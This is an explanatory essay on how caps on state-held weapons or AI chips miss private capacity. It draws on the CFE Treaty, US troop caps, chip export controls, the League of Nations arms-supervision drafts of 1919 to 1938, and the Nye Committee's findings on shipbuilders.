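# Supervising private producers and intermediaries under limits on state-held weapons or computing power

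## What a limit on government holdings leaves out

In arms control, a cap is an upper limit on how much of something a government may hold. Governments may agree on a cap, or a stronger state may impose one on a weaker state. Caps have applied to tanks, warships and soldiers, and recent proposals would extend them to the specialised computer chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). But a government's own stock is only part of what it could use. Private firms build many of the world's weapons, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that they owned about 80 percent of the computing capacity it covered for 2025. Supervision is meant to address what private parties hold. An authority uses licences, declarations, records and inspections to learn what they make, move and provide. Diplomats have argued about supervision since at least 1919, when the Covenant of the League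 of Nations raised the problem of private arms manufacture.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) shows what a cap on government holdings can leave out. The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed it in November 1990. It allowed each group 20,000 battle tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with no more than 16,500 of them in active units (NTI 1990). Article III exempts tanks that are still being manufactured, awaiting export or used only for research, provided this matches the state's normal practice. The negotiators saw the risk in these exemptions and required a state that reported an unusually high number of such tanks in more than two successive annual information exchanges to explain why if another party asked, but they set no ceiling on the factories.

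Weapons and computing hardware are state-held if a government or its armed forces own or operate them. A tank in an army depot is state-held, but the same model on a private maker's factory floor is private capacity. Servers in a defence ministry's own computer hall are state-held, but the chips the ministry can use through a commercial cloud account are not, even if they outnumber the chips in the hall.

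The private parties fall into a few roles, and one firm can play several of them.

| Role | In arms | In computing |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | A company that builds tanks for its own army and for export | Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC of Taiwan, which manufactures them |
| Foreign supplier | A shipyard that sells submarines to another country's navy | ASML of the Netherlands, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips |
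| Broker or distributor | A dealer who arranges a sale between a factory and a ministry without owning the goods | A distributor that buys chips in bulk and resells them inside servers |
| Provider of a service | A contractor whose mechanics maintain army helicopters | A cloud firm such as Amazon or Microsoft, which rents out the use of its chips |

An intermediary is any party between the producer and the user, such as a broker, distributor, freight firm, server maker or company that resells cloud time. In computing, a few large firms have most of the information a supervisor would want. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that an international chip registry could begin with reports from six of them: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

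### Chips, data centres and weights

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). These perform many calculations at once and so handle large amounts of data faster than an ordinary processor, according to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from a commission that advises the US Congress. During training, a model learns from data, which usually takes more computation than any other step in building the model. Training produces a set of learned numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights file and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

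Data centres are buildings that house these chips and their power supply, cooling and network. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures their size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, while one of 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

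A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, but people use the term both for a quantity of computation and for a rate per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) gives the conversion: a chip that performs one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) per second completes 86,400 petaFLOP in a day. An H100 runs at roughly that speed on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. An H100's TPP is about 16,000.

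A cap on computing power can count chips or the computation used in a training run, and the choice matters. No treaty limits computing power yet, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) drafts one that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and monitor clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Ten thousand H100-equivalents running at full capacity would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, while sixteen would need two years. A cap on chips alone therefore limits only how fast a government can train a model, and the government can make up for some of the lost speed by running its chips for longer.

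### What a government can use

Three quantities make up the capacity available to a government:

*available capacity = own holdings + (callable share × domestic private capacity) + what it can buy or rent abroad*

The callable share is the fraction of private capacity that the government can turn to its own use by a given deadline, whether by contract, order or seizure. The share depends on the deadline because a government can call on many more chips within a year than by tomorrow. Conversion time is how long a government needs to turn private capacity to its own use.

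In a hypothetical country, the government keeps to a cap of 100,000 chips. Domestic firms own another 900,000, and the government can call on a fifth of these, or 180,000, before its deadline. It also rents 50,000 abroad. Altogether it can use 330,000 chips, or 3.3 times its cap.

Tightening the cap does little here. If the other side negotiates it down by half, to 50,000 chips, the government can still use 280,000, only 15 percent fewer than before. The callable share matters more. A government that gave up all its own chips could make up the whole loss by raising that share from 20 percent to about 31 percent, which might require only a new procurement law and some standing contracts.

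Purchases abroad need to be handled separately from rentals. A tank or chip that a government buys becomes state-held on delivery and counts against the cap. Renting lets a government use more while staying within the limit, whereas buying abroad adds to what it could get quickly if it decided to break the limit or hide its purchases.

### Capacity that moves instead of disappearing

The example holds private capacity fixed, so it overstates the cap's effect. A government under a limit has a reason to shift work to firms, which is called the substitution effect. If a cap removes 100,000 state chips and the government replaces half of them through contracts with firms, the real cut is 50,000. The contracted chips count in full because the government already has the use of them. The callable share of a fifth applies only to chips that firms hold for other customers.

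US troop caps are a documented case of a similar limit, on people rather than weapons or computing power. In June 2016 the White House limited the force in Afghanistan to 9,800 uniformed personnel, and it set similar limits for Iraq and Syria. GAO's *Overseas Contingency Operations* (2016), testimony from Congress's audit office, describes how the Pentagon made the most of the troops it was allowed by relying on partner armies, air power, special forces, staff on temporary duty, and contractors, who in Afghanistan and Iraq sometimes outnumbered the troops. Armies hire contractors for many reasons and would have hired some without any cap, so the caps can't account for all of them.

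Army helicopters are a cleaner example. Because of the caps, the Army sent aviation brigades to Afghanistan without their mechanics, and contractors did the maintenance, so maintenance capacity probably hardly fell. Jim Dubik, a retired lieutenant general, told a hearing in December 2016 that replacing one brigade's mechanics took 400 to 500 contractors, at about $100 million a year. In the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Force Management Levels in Iraq and Afghanistan; Readiness and Strategic Considerations* (2017), he warned that these were ballpark figures gathered from friends in army aviation. If they are roughly right, the government paid $200,000 to $250,000 a year for each contractor. Meanwhile, the soldiers trained for the job stayed at home and lost practice.

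The subcommittee's chairwoman had also asked the Pentagon what this cost and had received no figures. GAO had not studied it either. The work had moved where even the country's own legislature had trouble counting it, and a foreign inspector would presumably have had more trouble. But a president set these caps on his own forces, and no rival was checking them, so they are evidence of the incentive to substitute but little evidence of how much substitution a treaty partner would tolerate.

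A cap with gaps can still be useful. At the same hearing, Carter Ham, a retired general, defended troop caps as a way for civilian leaders to tell commanders how large a commitment they intend. Between rival states, the better argument is that a cap can limit the forces ready for a surprise attack. The preamble of the CFE Treaty lists eliminating the capability for surprise attack as a high priority. A half-built tank is useless for such an attack, so the parties lost little by not counting factory stock.

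Private capacity is also harder to use in secret, because its owners, employees and customers know about it. If the government in the example took over 180,000 chips from cloud firms, it would cut off their users, some of whom would complain in public. The foreign owner of the 50,000 rented chips could switch them off. Roughly, a cap remains effective where converting private capacity to state use takes longer than other states need to notice and respond.

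Computing looks worse than tanks on this test. AI chips have both civilian and military uses, and a chip that serves a bank one day can serve a defence ministry the next without retooling. Training a large model can also take months, so a government that gets its chips a few weeks late may not lose much.

### Four channels

A government can obtain weapons or computing power outside a cap in four ways: through private production at home, supply from abroad, rented access, and the copying of designs or models.

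When production is private and domestic, firms own weapons or computing power that the government may not hold, and the government keeps some way to get access to them. Supply from abroad involves foreign makers and the brokers who act for them. It also creates a risk of diversion, in which a controlled item moves from its approved user or use to another. For example, a distributor may buy chips for a customer in one country, and the chips end up in a different one.

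Renting access is common in computing but has hardly any precedent in arms. Remote access means using the chips in someone else's data centre over a network, without possessing them. In the mid-2020s, companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips under US control. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that they could apparently rent time on these chips elsewhere, and that data centres were built in neighbouring countries to meet the demand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on dual-use goods, had earlier advised that its rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the reasoning that the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS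 changed its position in November 2026.

Copying is harder to account for because it changes how much a government can do with a given amount of capacity. With another country's blueprints, a government can start a production line without years of design work. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, it can skip the training and needs chips only to run the model. A cap on chips that negotiators had set to prevent training would then restrict a step the government no longer has to take. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a partial form of copying. USCC reports claims by the US companies Anthropic and OpenAI that Chinese laboratories have done this to their models on a large scale.

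### Agreed limits and imposed controls

A limit that states agree on differs from a control that one state imposes on another, so evidence about one applies only partly to the other. Under an agreed limit, each side accepts a restriction in return for the other's, and each can promise declarations and inspections on its own territory that also cover private firms. A state that imposes a control can give orders only to firms within its legal reach, and the target government, which has not consented, has strong reason to help its own buyers evade the control. The Treaty of Versailles falls between the two, because Germany signed it, but under duress.

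International limits on computing power exist only as proposals, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as conceptual or at an early stage of negotiation. Several of them would treat state and private owners alike. Koopmanschap and Barten state the general principle that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control, whoever owns it. Such a rule would cover the private capacity that a limit on government holdings misses, but it would require much more supervision. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues used deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still thought that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their forecast depends on equipment that states would first have to develop and install.

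Nearly all actual experience comes from US controls on China. On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced its rule on remote access as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. (The announcement uses "super intelligence (SI)" where earlier US documents used "AI".) Five days later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. As he described it in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the agreement covers how armed forces use the technology but does not limit how much of it they have. The limits on chips were still imposed by the US alone.

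The US record is a good guide to how firms and middlemen behave when a determined buyer wants what they sell, but a poor one to whether a government would honestly declare its own companies' chips, since none has yet promised to. Under an agreed limit, evasion might be rarer than the US experience suggests, because the buyer's government might police its own smugglers. But the record could also understate evasion, because a government set on cheating could use the private capacity already inside its borders, where another country's export licences are of little help.

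## Licensing and inspecting arms makers: the League of Nations drafts, 1919 to 1938

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations, an international organisation, in 1919, and it worked for nearly twenty years on plans to supervise each country's arms firms. In Article 8 of its founding treaty, the Covenant, members agreed that the private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections" and asked the League's Council to advise how to prevent its evil effects. The Council had to consider the needs of members that could not make the arms necessary for their own safety. This made it awkward to abolish private manufacture, the simplest remedy, because countries without an arms industry often bought from private firms abroad and would have to ask foreign governments for weapons if those firms closed.

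The Temporary Mixed Commission, a League advisory body, listed six objections to private arms manufacture in September 1921, which the Covenant had left unnamed. The League of Nations' *Progress Report to the General Commission* (1933) repeats five of them. Armament firms were accused of trying to bribe officials at home and abroad, spreading false reports about countries' military programmes, using newspapers they controlled to influence opinion, organising international rings that played countries off against each other, and organising trusts that raised prices. The remaining charge was that they stirred up war scares and pressed their own governments to arm.

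The list that opponents of private manufacture later quoted as a finding only recorded criticisms then in circulation, according to a British White Paper of May 1937 that the League of Nations' *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938) reprints. The sub-committee behind the list had heard no evidence, and in another passage it recorded the arguments for private manufacture too. Britain relied on private makers for its rearmament and had reason to play down the charges, but a British Royal Commission had made the same point about the list in 1936.

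Latvia gave something closer to testimony at a League enquiry in 1926. It said that firms had encouraged neighbouring states to compete in buying arms, and had sold outdated weapons and then offered improved ones to the same customer. It added that small buyers like itself paid too much because the firms acted together. Neither Latvia's complaint nor the 1921 list covers governments hiding weapons in their firms' factories, which is the danger that matters most for a cap.

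### Why the treaties of the 1920s stalled

Governments first tried to regulate the trade in arms. In September 1919 the Allied powers signed a convention at Saint-Germain that provided for licences and "publicity", the interwar term for compulsory reporting and publication of arms orders, output and trade. It never came into force, mainly because the United States did not ratify it. In June 1925 governments signed another convention, which kept the same general system with some changes. Seventeen states ratified it, according to the League of Nations' *National Control of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938), but some had made their ratification conditional on that of other states, which had not ratified. Britain's would take effect only once nine of the principal arms-making countries had ratified. In June 1936 a minister admitted in the British Parliament that only three of them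 had done so (Hansard, 1936).

The 1925 convention covered arms that crossed a border. Its published trade returns would let neighbours follow the growth of an importing country's arsenal, but would tell them almost nothing about the rifles a producing country made and kept. The delegate of Persia, an importing country, said in 1934 that the convention did not exist for Persia. The Swiss delegate, Gorgé, called it still-born. He said in the minutes attached to the League of Nations' *Note by the President of the Conference* (1934) that many signatories, including Switzerland, would not ratify it until there was a matching treaty on manufacture.

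A League commission drafted a treaty on arms manufacture in 1929. In Article 8 of the Covenant, League members had objected only to private manufacture, and governments could not agree on how far the new rules should apply to state arsenals. The French delegate, Aubert, later argued that both texts failed because they did nothing about the inequality between countries that made arms and those that did not, or between private and state factories in the same country.

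According to a French note of 1937, included in the League's 1938 survey, the navy produced a very large proportion of its warships, guns and ammunition in its own arsenals. The air ministry had no factories and bought every airframe and engine from private industry. Rules that covered only private makers would therefore have revealed the growth of France's air force but much less about its fleet. A country with the opposite arrangement would have revealed its navy, and comparing the two countries' returns would have meant little.

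The matter then went to the Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932. Its committee on the arms trade and manufacture split over whether private manufacture should exist, and in February 1933 it voted to refer that question to the full conference. The rules for factories also depended on whether the main treaty would cap weapons or merely publicise them, which the committee did not know.

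Forty governments answered a questionnaire about their laws. Japan required official authorisation even to repair firearms. Norway required no authorisation to make weapons of war, and the US federal government issued no permits either. In France, a law of 1885 let anyone make guns and unfilled shells, but makers of models used by the French military had to notify the local prefect and keep a register. Some governments may therefore not have known what their firms were producing, and could hardly have reported it to the League.

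### The draft articles of July 1934

The United States broke the deadlock when it offered on 29 May 1934 to work out an international system for regulating arms manufacture and trade. On 15 June its delegation produced a memorandum proposing national licences, publicity for all production, and inspection under an international body. The committee turned this into nine draft articles, lettered A to I, and adopted them on 2 July. Germany and Italy were not among the twenty delegations on the committee, and Japan's delegate promised only to forward the results to Tokyo.

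Article A made each government entirely responsible for arms manufacture and trade on its territory, so a government could no longer answer a complaint by blaming a private firm. Article B obliged it to pass the laws needed for strict supervision. Article C tied the scheme to caps that the conference still hoped to agree on, with the figures to be set out in annexes not yet written. A government would prohibit forbidden types of weapon, and it would not make, allow others to make, or import for its own use more weapons than its cap allowed.

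Article D required firms to hold a government licence to make arms and another to export or import them. Each manufacturing licence, under Article E, had to name the maker and its principal works, list the weapons or components it could make, and require it to report every order to the government immediately. Delegations had earlier disagreed on whether these licences should be national or international. The draft left them to national authorities but made some of the clauses compulsory.

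Article F passed the information on. Each government would send the Permanent Disarmament Commission, a body that the main treaty would establish, the following:

- a list of state arsenals and the weapons each one made
- copies of all manufacturing licences
- a list of the orders that arsenals and licensed firms received, whoever had placed them
- copies of import and export licences, some days before the goods moved
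- a yearly statement of everything made, imported and exported

The Commission would publish all of it. The committee left the deadlines blank, but they mattered a great deal, because a list of orders that reaches other governments within ten days can warn them of a build-up, while one that arrives after a year is mostly useful as a historical record.

Article G required governments to carry out large replacement programmes in stages and to announce the stages in advance, so a burst of orders outside the announced programme would have stood out.

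Articles H and I provided for "permanent and automatic" inspection to verify that output and trade matched the rules, but the committee put off the details. A later American draft, in US State Department correspondence, suggests that "automatic" might have meant one routine inspection a year, with more whenever the Commission wanted them. A footnote to Article H exempted manufacturing processes, trade secrets and the financial administration of firms.

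The exemption worried Aubert. He accepted that firms had legitimate secrets, but insisted that inspectors must sometimes see the "stores accounts", the warehouse records of materials and weapons coming in and going out. Gorgé worried that published orders could help a firm's competitors, and asked for a solution that would not encourage commercial espionage.

### One order for guns

Suppose a treaty caps a country at 500 field guns. The country has 460 and orders 40 more from a private firm. The firm already holds a licence for field guns, and the Commission has a copy. The firm reports the order to its government, which includes it in the next list it sends to Geneva. At the end of the year, the government reports that its factories made 40 field guns. If the Commission knows the size of the existing stock, it can see that the country has reached its cap.

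If the 40 guns are for a foreign army, the maker's government files a copy of the export licence and the buyer's government files a copy of the import licence before the guns are shipped. Both governments then include the guns in their yearly statements.

Suppose the firm makes another 100 guns that are not on any list of orders. What gets discovered depends on who is keeping the guns secret.

| Who hides the order | What the papers would show | What inspectors could add |
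|---|---|---|
| A firm that exports without telling its government | An import on the buyer's return with no matching export | Guns that left the factory without a licence |
| An exporting government and its firm | The same mismatch, if the buyer reports honestly | Stores accounts that do not match declared output |
| Both the exporting and the importing government | Nothing | The same, if the stores accounts are genuine |
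| A government that buys from a licensed firm at home | Nothing | The same, if the stores accounts are genuine |
| A government that buys from an unlicensed firm at home | Nothing | Possibly nothing, since the draft did not settle whether inspectors could enter unlicensed works |

The paperwork is most reliable when two parties with different interests report the same transaction. A government that buys guns at home has no foreign counterpart whose records could contradict its own. The same officials would prepare both the list of orders and the yearly statement, so false entries in one would match false entries in the other.

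Inspectors might still notice that a factory had taken in far more gun steel than 40 guns needed. But they could not check the firm's books to see who had paid for the rest, because financial administration was exempt from inspection. The French delegation proposed that governments publish how much they had set aside and how much they had paid for each category of weapon. To hide 100 guns, a government would then have had to falsify its military accounts as well.

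Unlicensed works would have been even harder to supervise, because an inspectorate working from a list of licensed arms makers would overlook a locomotive plant that had never made a gun. Aubert anticipated this problem. He wanted a closer watch over factories that received orders "directly or indirectly", and stricter supervision the more civilian the goods appeared. He thought the dates of laying down and completion, some general characteristics and an occasional check might be enough for a warship, but that aircraft, explosives and chemicals would require permanent on-site supervision.

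### State arsenals under the same rules

The draft articles applied equally to state and private makers, apart from procedures that could only concern a private firm. This removed the unequal treatment that had held up the 1929 draft. It also let the committee postpone the dispute over abolition, because delegations could accept common duties for all factories without agreeing on who should own them. Although Poland had called for private arms factories to be nationalised, its delegate fully approved the text.

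Treating state arsenals and private firms equally makes sense for a cap in any case. A gun has the same military value whichever of them makes it. If only firms had to report, a government could hide an order by giving it to an arsenal. Work would then have moved from firms to the state, the reverse of the substitution effect.

A private maker still needed a licence, which expired after a set number of years, while a state arsenal only had to appear on its government's list. But the orders and output of both had to be reported, and both were open to inspection.

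### What the drug treaties could offer

The League already had a design for capping the output of private firms in the narcotics trade. In November 1932 Salvador de Madariaga, the Spanish representative on its Council, proposed that the Secretariat tell the Disarmament Conference what the League had learned from supervising that trade. The resulting League of Nations memorandum, *Analogies between the Problem of the Traffic in Narcotic Drugs* (1933), focused largely on a 1931 drug convention that was due to come into force in July 1933.

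The 1931 convention capped world manufacture by adding up what each country needed. Suppose three countries expect to use 400, 350 and 250 kilograms of morphine in a year for medicine and science. Each sends its estimate to an international board, and a four-person supervisory body examines it. The body can ask for explanations, change an estimate with the government's consent, and write one for any country that sends none. Leaving stocks aside, the three countries together may use 1,000 kilograms. If only the first country manufactures morphine, it can make 400 kilograms for itself and up to 600 to fill the others' orders. If it ends the year with 50 kilograms too much, it must make 50 kilograms less the next year.

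Every international drug shipment needed an import certificate and an export authorisation. The importer's government could not approve more than the country's estimate allowed, and the exporter's government could authorise the shipment only after seeing the certificate. Within each country, makers needed licences and reported every quarter how much of each drug they had received, made, used and kept in stock. The international board received trade figures every quarter and fuller statistics once a year. If a country exceeded its estimate, the board could ask its government to explain.

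The Secretariat thought that arms makers and dealers could, technically, follow nearly all of the reporting rules. It also thought that the same sequence of controls could apply to arms, with estimates before the year began, supervision during it and a check of the figures afterwards. The proposed Permanent Disarmament Commission could act as supervisor. Arms would be easier to control than drugs in one respect, because drugs are valuable in small quantities and far easier to trade secretly.

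The Secretariat was more doubtful about licensing. A licence to make drugs was partly a test of character, since a dishonest manufacturer could sell to addicts without the government's knowledge. The Secretariat reasoned that an arms maker could presumably make illicit sales only if its own government connived, so the maker's character mattered less than in the drug trade and international control over governments mattered more. An undeclared order for guns, for example, is hardest to find when the government is the customer.

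The two industries were also structured differently. Many drug companies specialised in particular products and belonged to cartels, so a government could give a cartel one quota and let its members divide it. Arms firms were larger, more numerous and less specialised. The Secretariat doubted that a limit on their output could work unless each firm's licence included a separate quota. It also saw no practical way to track the firms' raw materials, which were ordinary metals and chemicals. A committee of the conference had already rejected controls on dual-use chemicals as impracticable.

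The largest difference was political. A country's need for morphine depends on its patients, but the number of guns it thinks it needs rises when a neighbour buys more. If governments had submitted their own estimates of the arms they required, the total would have been little more than a forecast of the arms race. The Secretariat recognised that the analogy with drugs was close only if a disarmament treaty had already set the limits. The drug system could have helped to enforce those limits, but governments would have had to negotiate them first.

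The committee had still not studied the memorandum in June 1933, and the articles of 1934 left out one of the drug system's better ideas. They required copies of import and export licences but did not make the export licence depend on the import licence. Venezuela's delegate, Zumeta, asked for an assurance that a government would issue an export licence only after seeing the buyer's import licence, but the adopted text contains no such rule.

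### Inspection without a cap

The articles of July 1934 were meant for a general disarmament treaty, and Aubert had this recorded in the minutes. But that treaty was already in serious trouble. Germany had left the conference in October 1933. In January 1934 the conference's president, Arthur Henderson, reminded delegates that differences on several political questions had been too great for a full discussion to be worthwhile, according to his letter in the League of Nations' *Conference Documents* (1936). In November 1934 the United States proposed a longer draft covering arms manufacture, the arms trade and the Permanent Disarmament Commission, but it set no limits on weapons.

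The British government saw less reason for inspection if arms were not limited. Anthony Eden, then Lord Privy Seal, explained its position to the House of Commons on 5 March 1935 (Hansard, 1935). He divided supervision into a "basis" of documents and a "superstructure" of inspection visits. Britain supported the basis, in which the Commission would collect and compare governments' returns and ask the governments about anything doubtful. In January 1934 it had also agreed to accept inspection as part of a disarmament treaty. Eden said that if states had promised to build no more six-inch guns, they would naturally want to check that the promise was being kept. The new draft set no limits, so he preferred a simpler system that was more likely to succeed.

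Herbert Samuel, a Liberal, was unconvinced. He said the treaty was supposed to produce accurate information, so somebody had to be able to check it. He asked who would have the power to investigate if a country was making three times as many arms as it declared and secretly shipping them elsewhere. Samuel had the better argument, because a false return does damage even without a cap, since other governments may plan their own forces around it. Eden's point about simplicity is harder to dismiss, given how many states had failed to ratify even the 1925 convention.

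Britain also wanted the returns to give less detail. Geoffrey Mander, the critic who had opened the debate, complained that the British amendments would replace the numbers of each weapon with total values. A government could then have reported the same sum for a few heavy guns as for many rifles, and other states could not have compared that sum with a limit on the number of guns.

The government gave a further reason in the House of Lords that April. According to Hansard (1935), its spokesman said that international committees in every country were unnecessary because everyone had agreed on national control of manufacture and trade. This overstates the agreement, since the 1934 text left licensing to governments but gave the Permanent Disarmament Commission the job of arranging inspections.

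Other governments had their own reasons for wanting inspectors. France saw them as a source of security. Aubert argued that an aggressor would usually first have to place more orders and work its factories harder, and that a permanent inspectorate would probably notice. The American delegate, Wilson, had told the committee in 1934 that disclosure would expose preparations for a surprise attack. He also valued the short text because ordinary people could understand it and press their governments to adopt it. Mander listed the Soviet Union, Spain, Czechoslovakia and China as supporters of inspection too.

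Eden said that Italy's view was very close to Britain's and that Poland's was somewhat similar. If he was right about Poland, its support for international control had weakened since the previous July, when its delegate endorsed such control without reservation. The Soviet delegation wanted to go further than the majority by including materials made only for chemical and incendiary warfare. The majority refused because technical experts had found it impossible to draw up a list of them.

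The committee reported in April 1935. Its members agreed unanimously on some articles, but only a majority or a minority supported others, and governments took the text no further. The British White Paper of 1937 still expressed full sympathy with the American principles, but said there was little use in pursuing one part of the armaments problem while the international situation was so bad. Britain preferred to start with a convention on publishing defence spending, which it would accept if the other principal powers did.

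The collapse of the wider conference explains much of this failure. It left Article C without numbers, and it probably caused most of the quarrel over inspection, since Britain had promised to admit inspectors under a treaty with caps. But the 1925 convention had required much less, and it was short of ratifications before the conference opened. Whatever Germany did, a state that published its firms' sales while its competitors kept theirs private presumably expected to lose business.

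The drafts also had weaknesses that would have remained even if the conference had succeeded. Delegates would still have had to decide whether inspectors could enter unlicensed works, and how much they could learn without a firm's financial books. A government could most easily have hidden an order in those works or those books. Nobody ever inspected a factory under the draft articles, so it is unknown how often inspectors would have found a hidden order.

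### What governments adopted at home

With no treaty in sight, the League's Assembly recommended in September 1937 that members consider supervising their own arms industries on the basis of the Geneva drafts. A Secretariat survey of fourteen countries, published in April 1938, shows that many already did so in some form. Nine required authorisation to manufacture at least some kinds of arms. Belgium, Britain and the United States relied on declarations or registration, Norway had central supervision, and the Soviet Union owned its whole arms industry. Almost all fourteen countries licensed exports.

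Denmark and France had reported in 1933 that arms manufacture was largely unrestricted, but both had since introduced licences. The Secretariat credited the 1925 convention and the later drafts with considerable influence. The definitions partly support this, since Belgium, Czechoslovakia, France and the United States had all based their official lists of war materials on the one the committee drew up at Geneva. But the French government, which had also taken part of the industry into public ownership in 1936, wrote that domestic considerations had shaped its 1935 decrees much more than the League's work had.

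The survey describes laws but contains little about enforcement, because the Secretariat could find too little information on how they worked in practice. It omits Japan for lack of reliable information. A government can also have a licensing law while rearming rapidly, as Germany did when it passed one for firearms and ammunition in March 1938. Through licensing, a government learns what its own firms are doing, but other governments learn this only if it shares the information.

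The United States came closest to claiming that it had carried out the drafts on its own, telling the League in late 1937 that its laws would allow it to comply with practically all of the 1925 convention and the articles of April 1935. Arms makers, importers and exporters had to register with the Secretary of State, and most paid $500 for a five-year certificate. They needed a licence for every import or export and had to keep records open to official inspection. Each year a board of cabinet members sent Congress a report listing the registered firms and details of the licences. But the compulsory records covered only imports, exports and manufacture for export. Like the 1925 convention, the law did not require records of arms made for the home government, such as guns an American firm made for the US Army.

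## Public ownership in place of supervision

Many critics of private arms makers wanted governments to take over the factories instead of supervising them. At the Disarmament Conference, Denmark, France, Poland and Spain proposed abolishing private manufacture, according to Komarnicki's *Progress Report of the Committee for the Regulation of the Trade*. The British Labour Party argued for the same in Parliament. These critics argued that arms firms earn more when governments arm, and so work against limits on weapons. They thought limits would be safer if the state made all the arms, because a government has no such profit to protect and has to answer for what its own arsenals make.

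Two official inquiries examined this case, a US Senate special committee appointed in 1934 under Gerald Nye of North Dakota and a British Royal Commission appointed in 1935. Most of the hard evidence is American because the Nye Committee, unlike the British commission, could seize company letters.

### What the shipbuilders earned

By February 1936 the Nye Committee had held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Its case on profits was strong. The U.S. Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) lists profits of 22 to 37 percent on six cruisers and 57.9 percent for Carnegie Steel on one armour contract. The committee took these figures from the companies and lacked the staff to check them, but firms had little reason to exaggerate their profits to hostile senators. Shipbuilders also admitted that they had raised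 their prices in 1933 because the Navy had so much work to offer.

Congress had first tried to limit profits without taking over the firms. A 1934 law let a naval shipbuilder keep a profit of 10 percent of the contract price and required it to pay the rest to the Treasury. The law's weak point was overhead, the general costs of running a yard, which accountants have to divide among the ships built there. If a yard spends $8 million on a cruiser and sells it for $10 million, it owes the Treasury $1 million of its $2 million profit. But if it also charges the cruiser with $1 million of overhead that belongs to its merchant ships, the profit on paper falls to $1 million and it owes nothing.

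Shipbuilders and their suppliers met in May 1934 to discuss how to count overhead. The president of Sperry Gyroscope, a Navy supplier, thought the tax bureau would have a hard time resisting them if they all used the same rules. An executive of New York Shipbuilding denied that they had planned arbitrary charges, and nobody had yet audited a ship under the new law. But the committee had some evidence that Bath Iron Works had moved $60,000 of costs from a lighthouse tender and a tug to a destroyer. To catch such transfers, auditors would have had to check all of a yard's civilian work as well as its warships. Four of the seven senators concluded that firms could evade regulation too easily and that the government should own the plants.

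### William Shearer in Geneva

The U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) also gives good evidence that firms fought arms limits. The committee found no record of any munitions company supporting a proposal to limit arms, and it found plenty of opposition. In 1924, for example, a Belgian firm that made Colt guns under licence suggested ways to prolong the international talks on the arms trade and wear out the people conducting them. Du Pont's representatives expected the 1925 convention to cause a few inconveniences but not to seriously obstruct their exports.

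The best-known case is William Shearer, who campaigned for a larger US navy. In the summer of 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to extend their limits on battleships to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The US Navy had recently given three shipbuilding companies cruiser orders worth $53.7 million, and an agreement would have cut these orders substantially. The companies secretly hired Shearer for $25,000 to attend.

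The details came out in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for another $257,655. Time's *National Affairs* reported his claim that he had spent large sums to "break up" the conference. President Herbert Hoover demanded an explanation, and the president of Bethlehem Steel replied in a letter that accompanies Hoover's *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929). Bethlehem claimed that the firms had employed Shearer only as an observer, and that its top managers ended the arrangement once they learned of it in December 1927. The Nye Committee found that shipbuilders nevertheless kept paying him into 1929. The Australian Press Association reported that the president of New York Shipbuilding gave the total as about $46,750.

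Shearer worked mostly by giving reporters a daily sheet of naval figures. A New York Times correspondent quoted by Time recalled that even British reporters consulted the figures and had to admit they were correct. He added that if the firms had hired Shearer to help wreck the conference, people in Geneva would have thought he earned his money. But under oath, Shearer himself did not claim to have broken up the conference, according to the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*.

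The conference probably failed for other reasons. Lisio (2014), in *War at the Peace Table*, blames the British Admiralty, which had promised the Americans equality in all auxiliary warships without meaning to grant it. President Calvin Coolidge ended the talks when Britain insisted on eliminating 8-inch guns from future cruisers. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* also gives the cruiser dispute as the immediate cause. Three years later, in London, the same three governments agreed to limit cruisers, although American yards still had an interest in building them. The Shearer affair proves that firms secretly paid for influence over an arms conference, but there is little sign that this influence decided the outcome.

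### Whether a state would answer for its arsenals

The affair also weakens the claim that governments would be more open about their own factories. Shearer testified that an American admiral had urged him to go to Geneva and that he had received secret Navy information. The committee found signs that the Navy used the shipbuilders to lobby for its own interests. Navy officials had also given congressional committees a profit figure of $983,000 for the cruiser *Chester*, when the builder's own figure was $2.9 million. Under public ownership, these same officials would have run the yards and reported on them.

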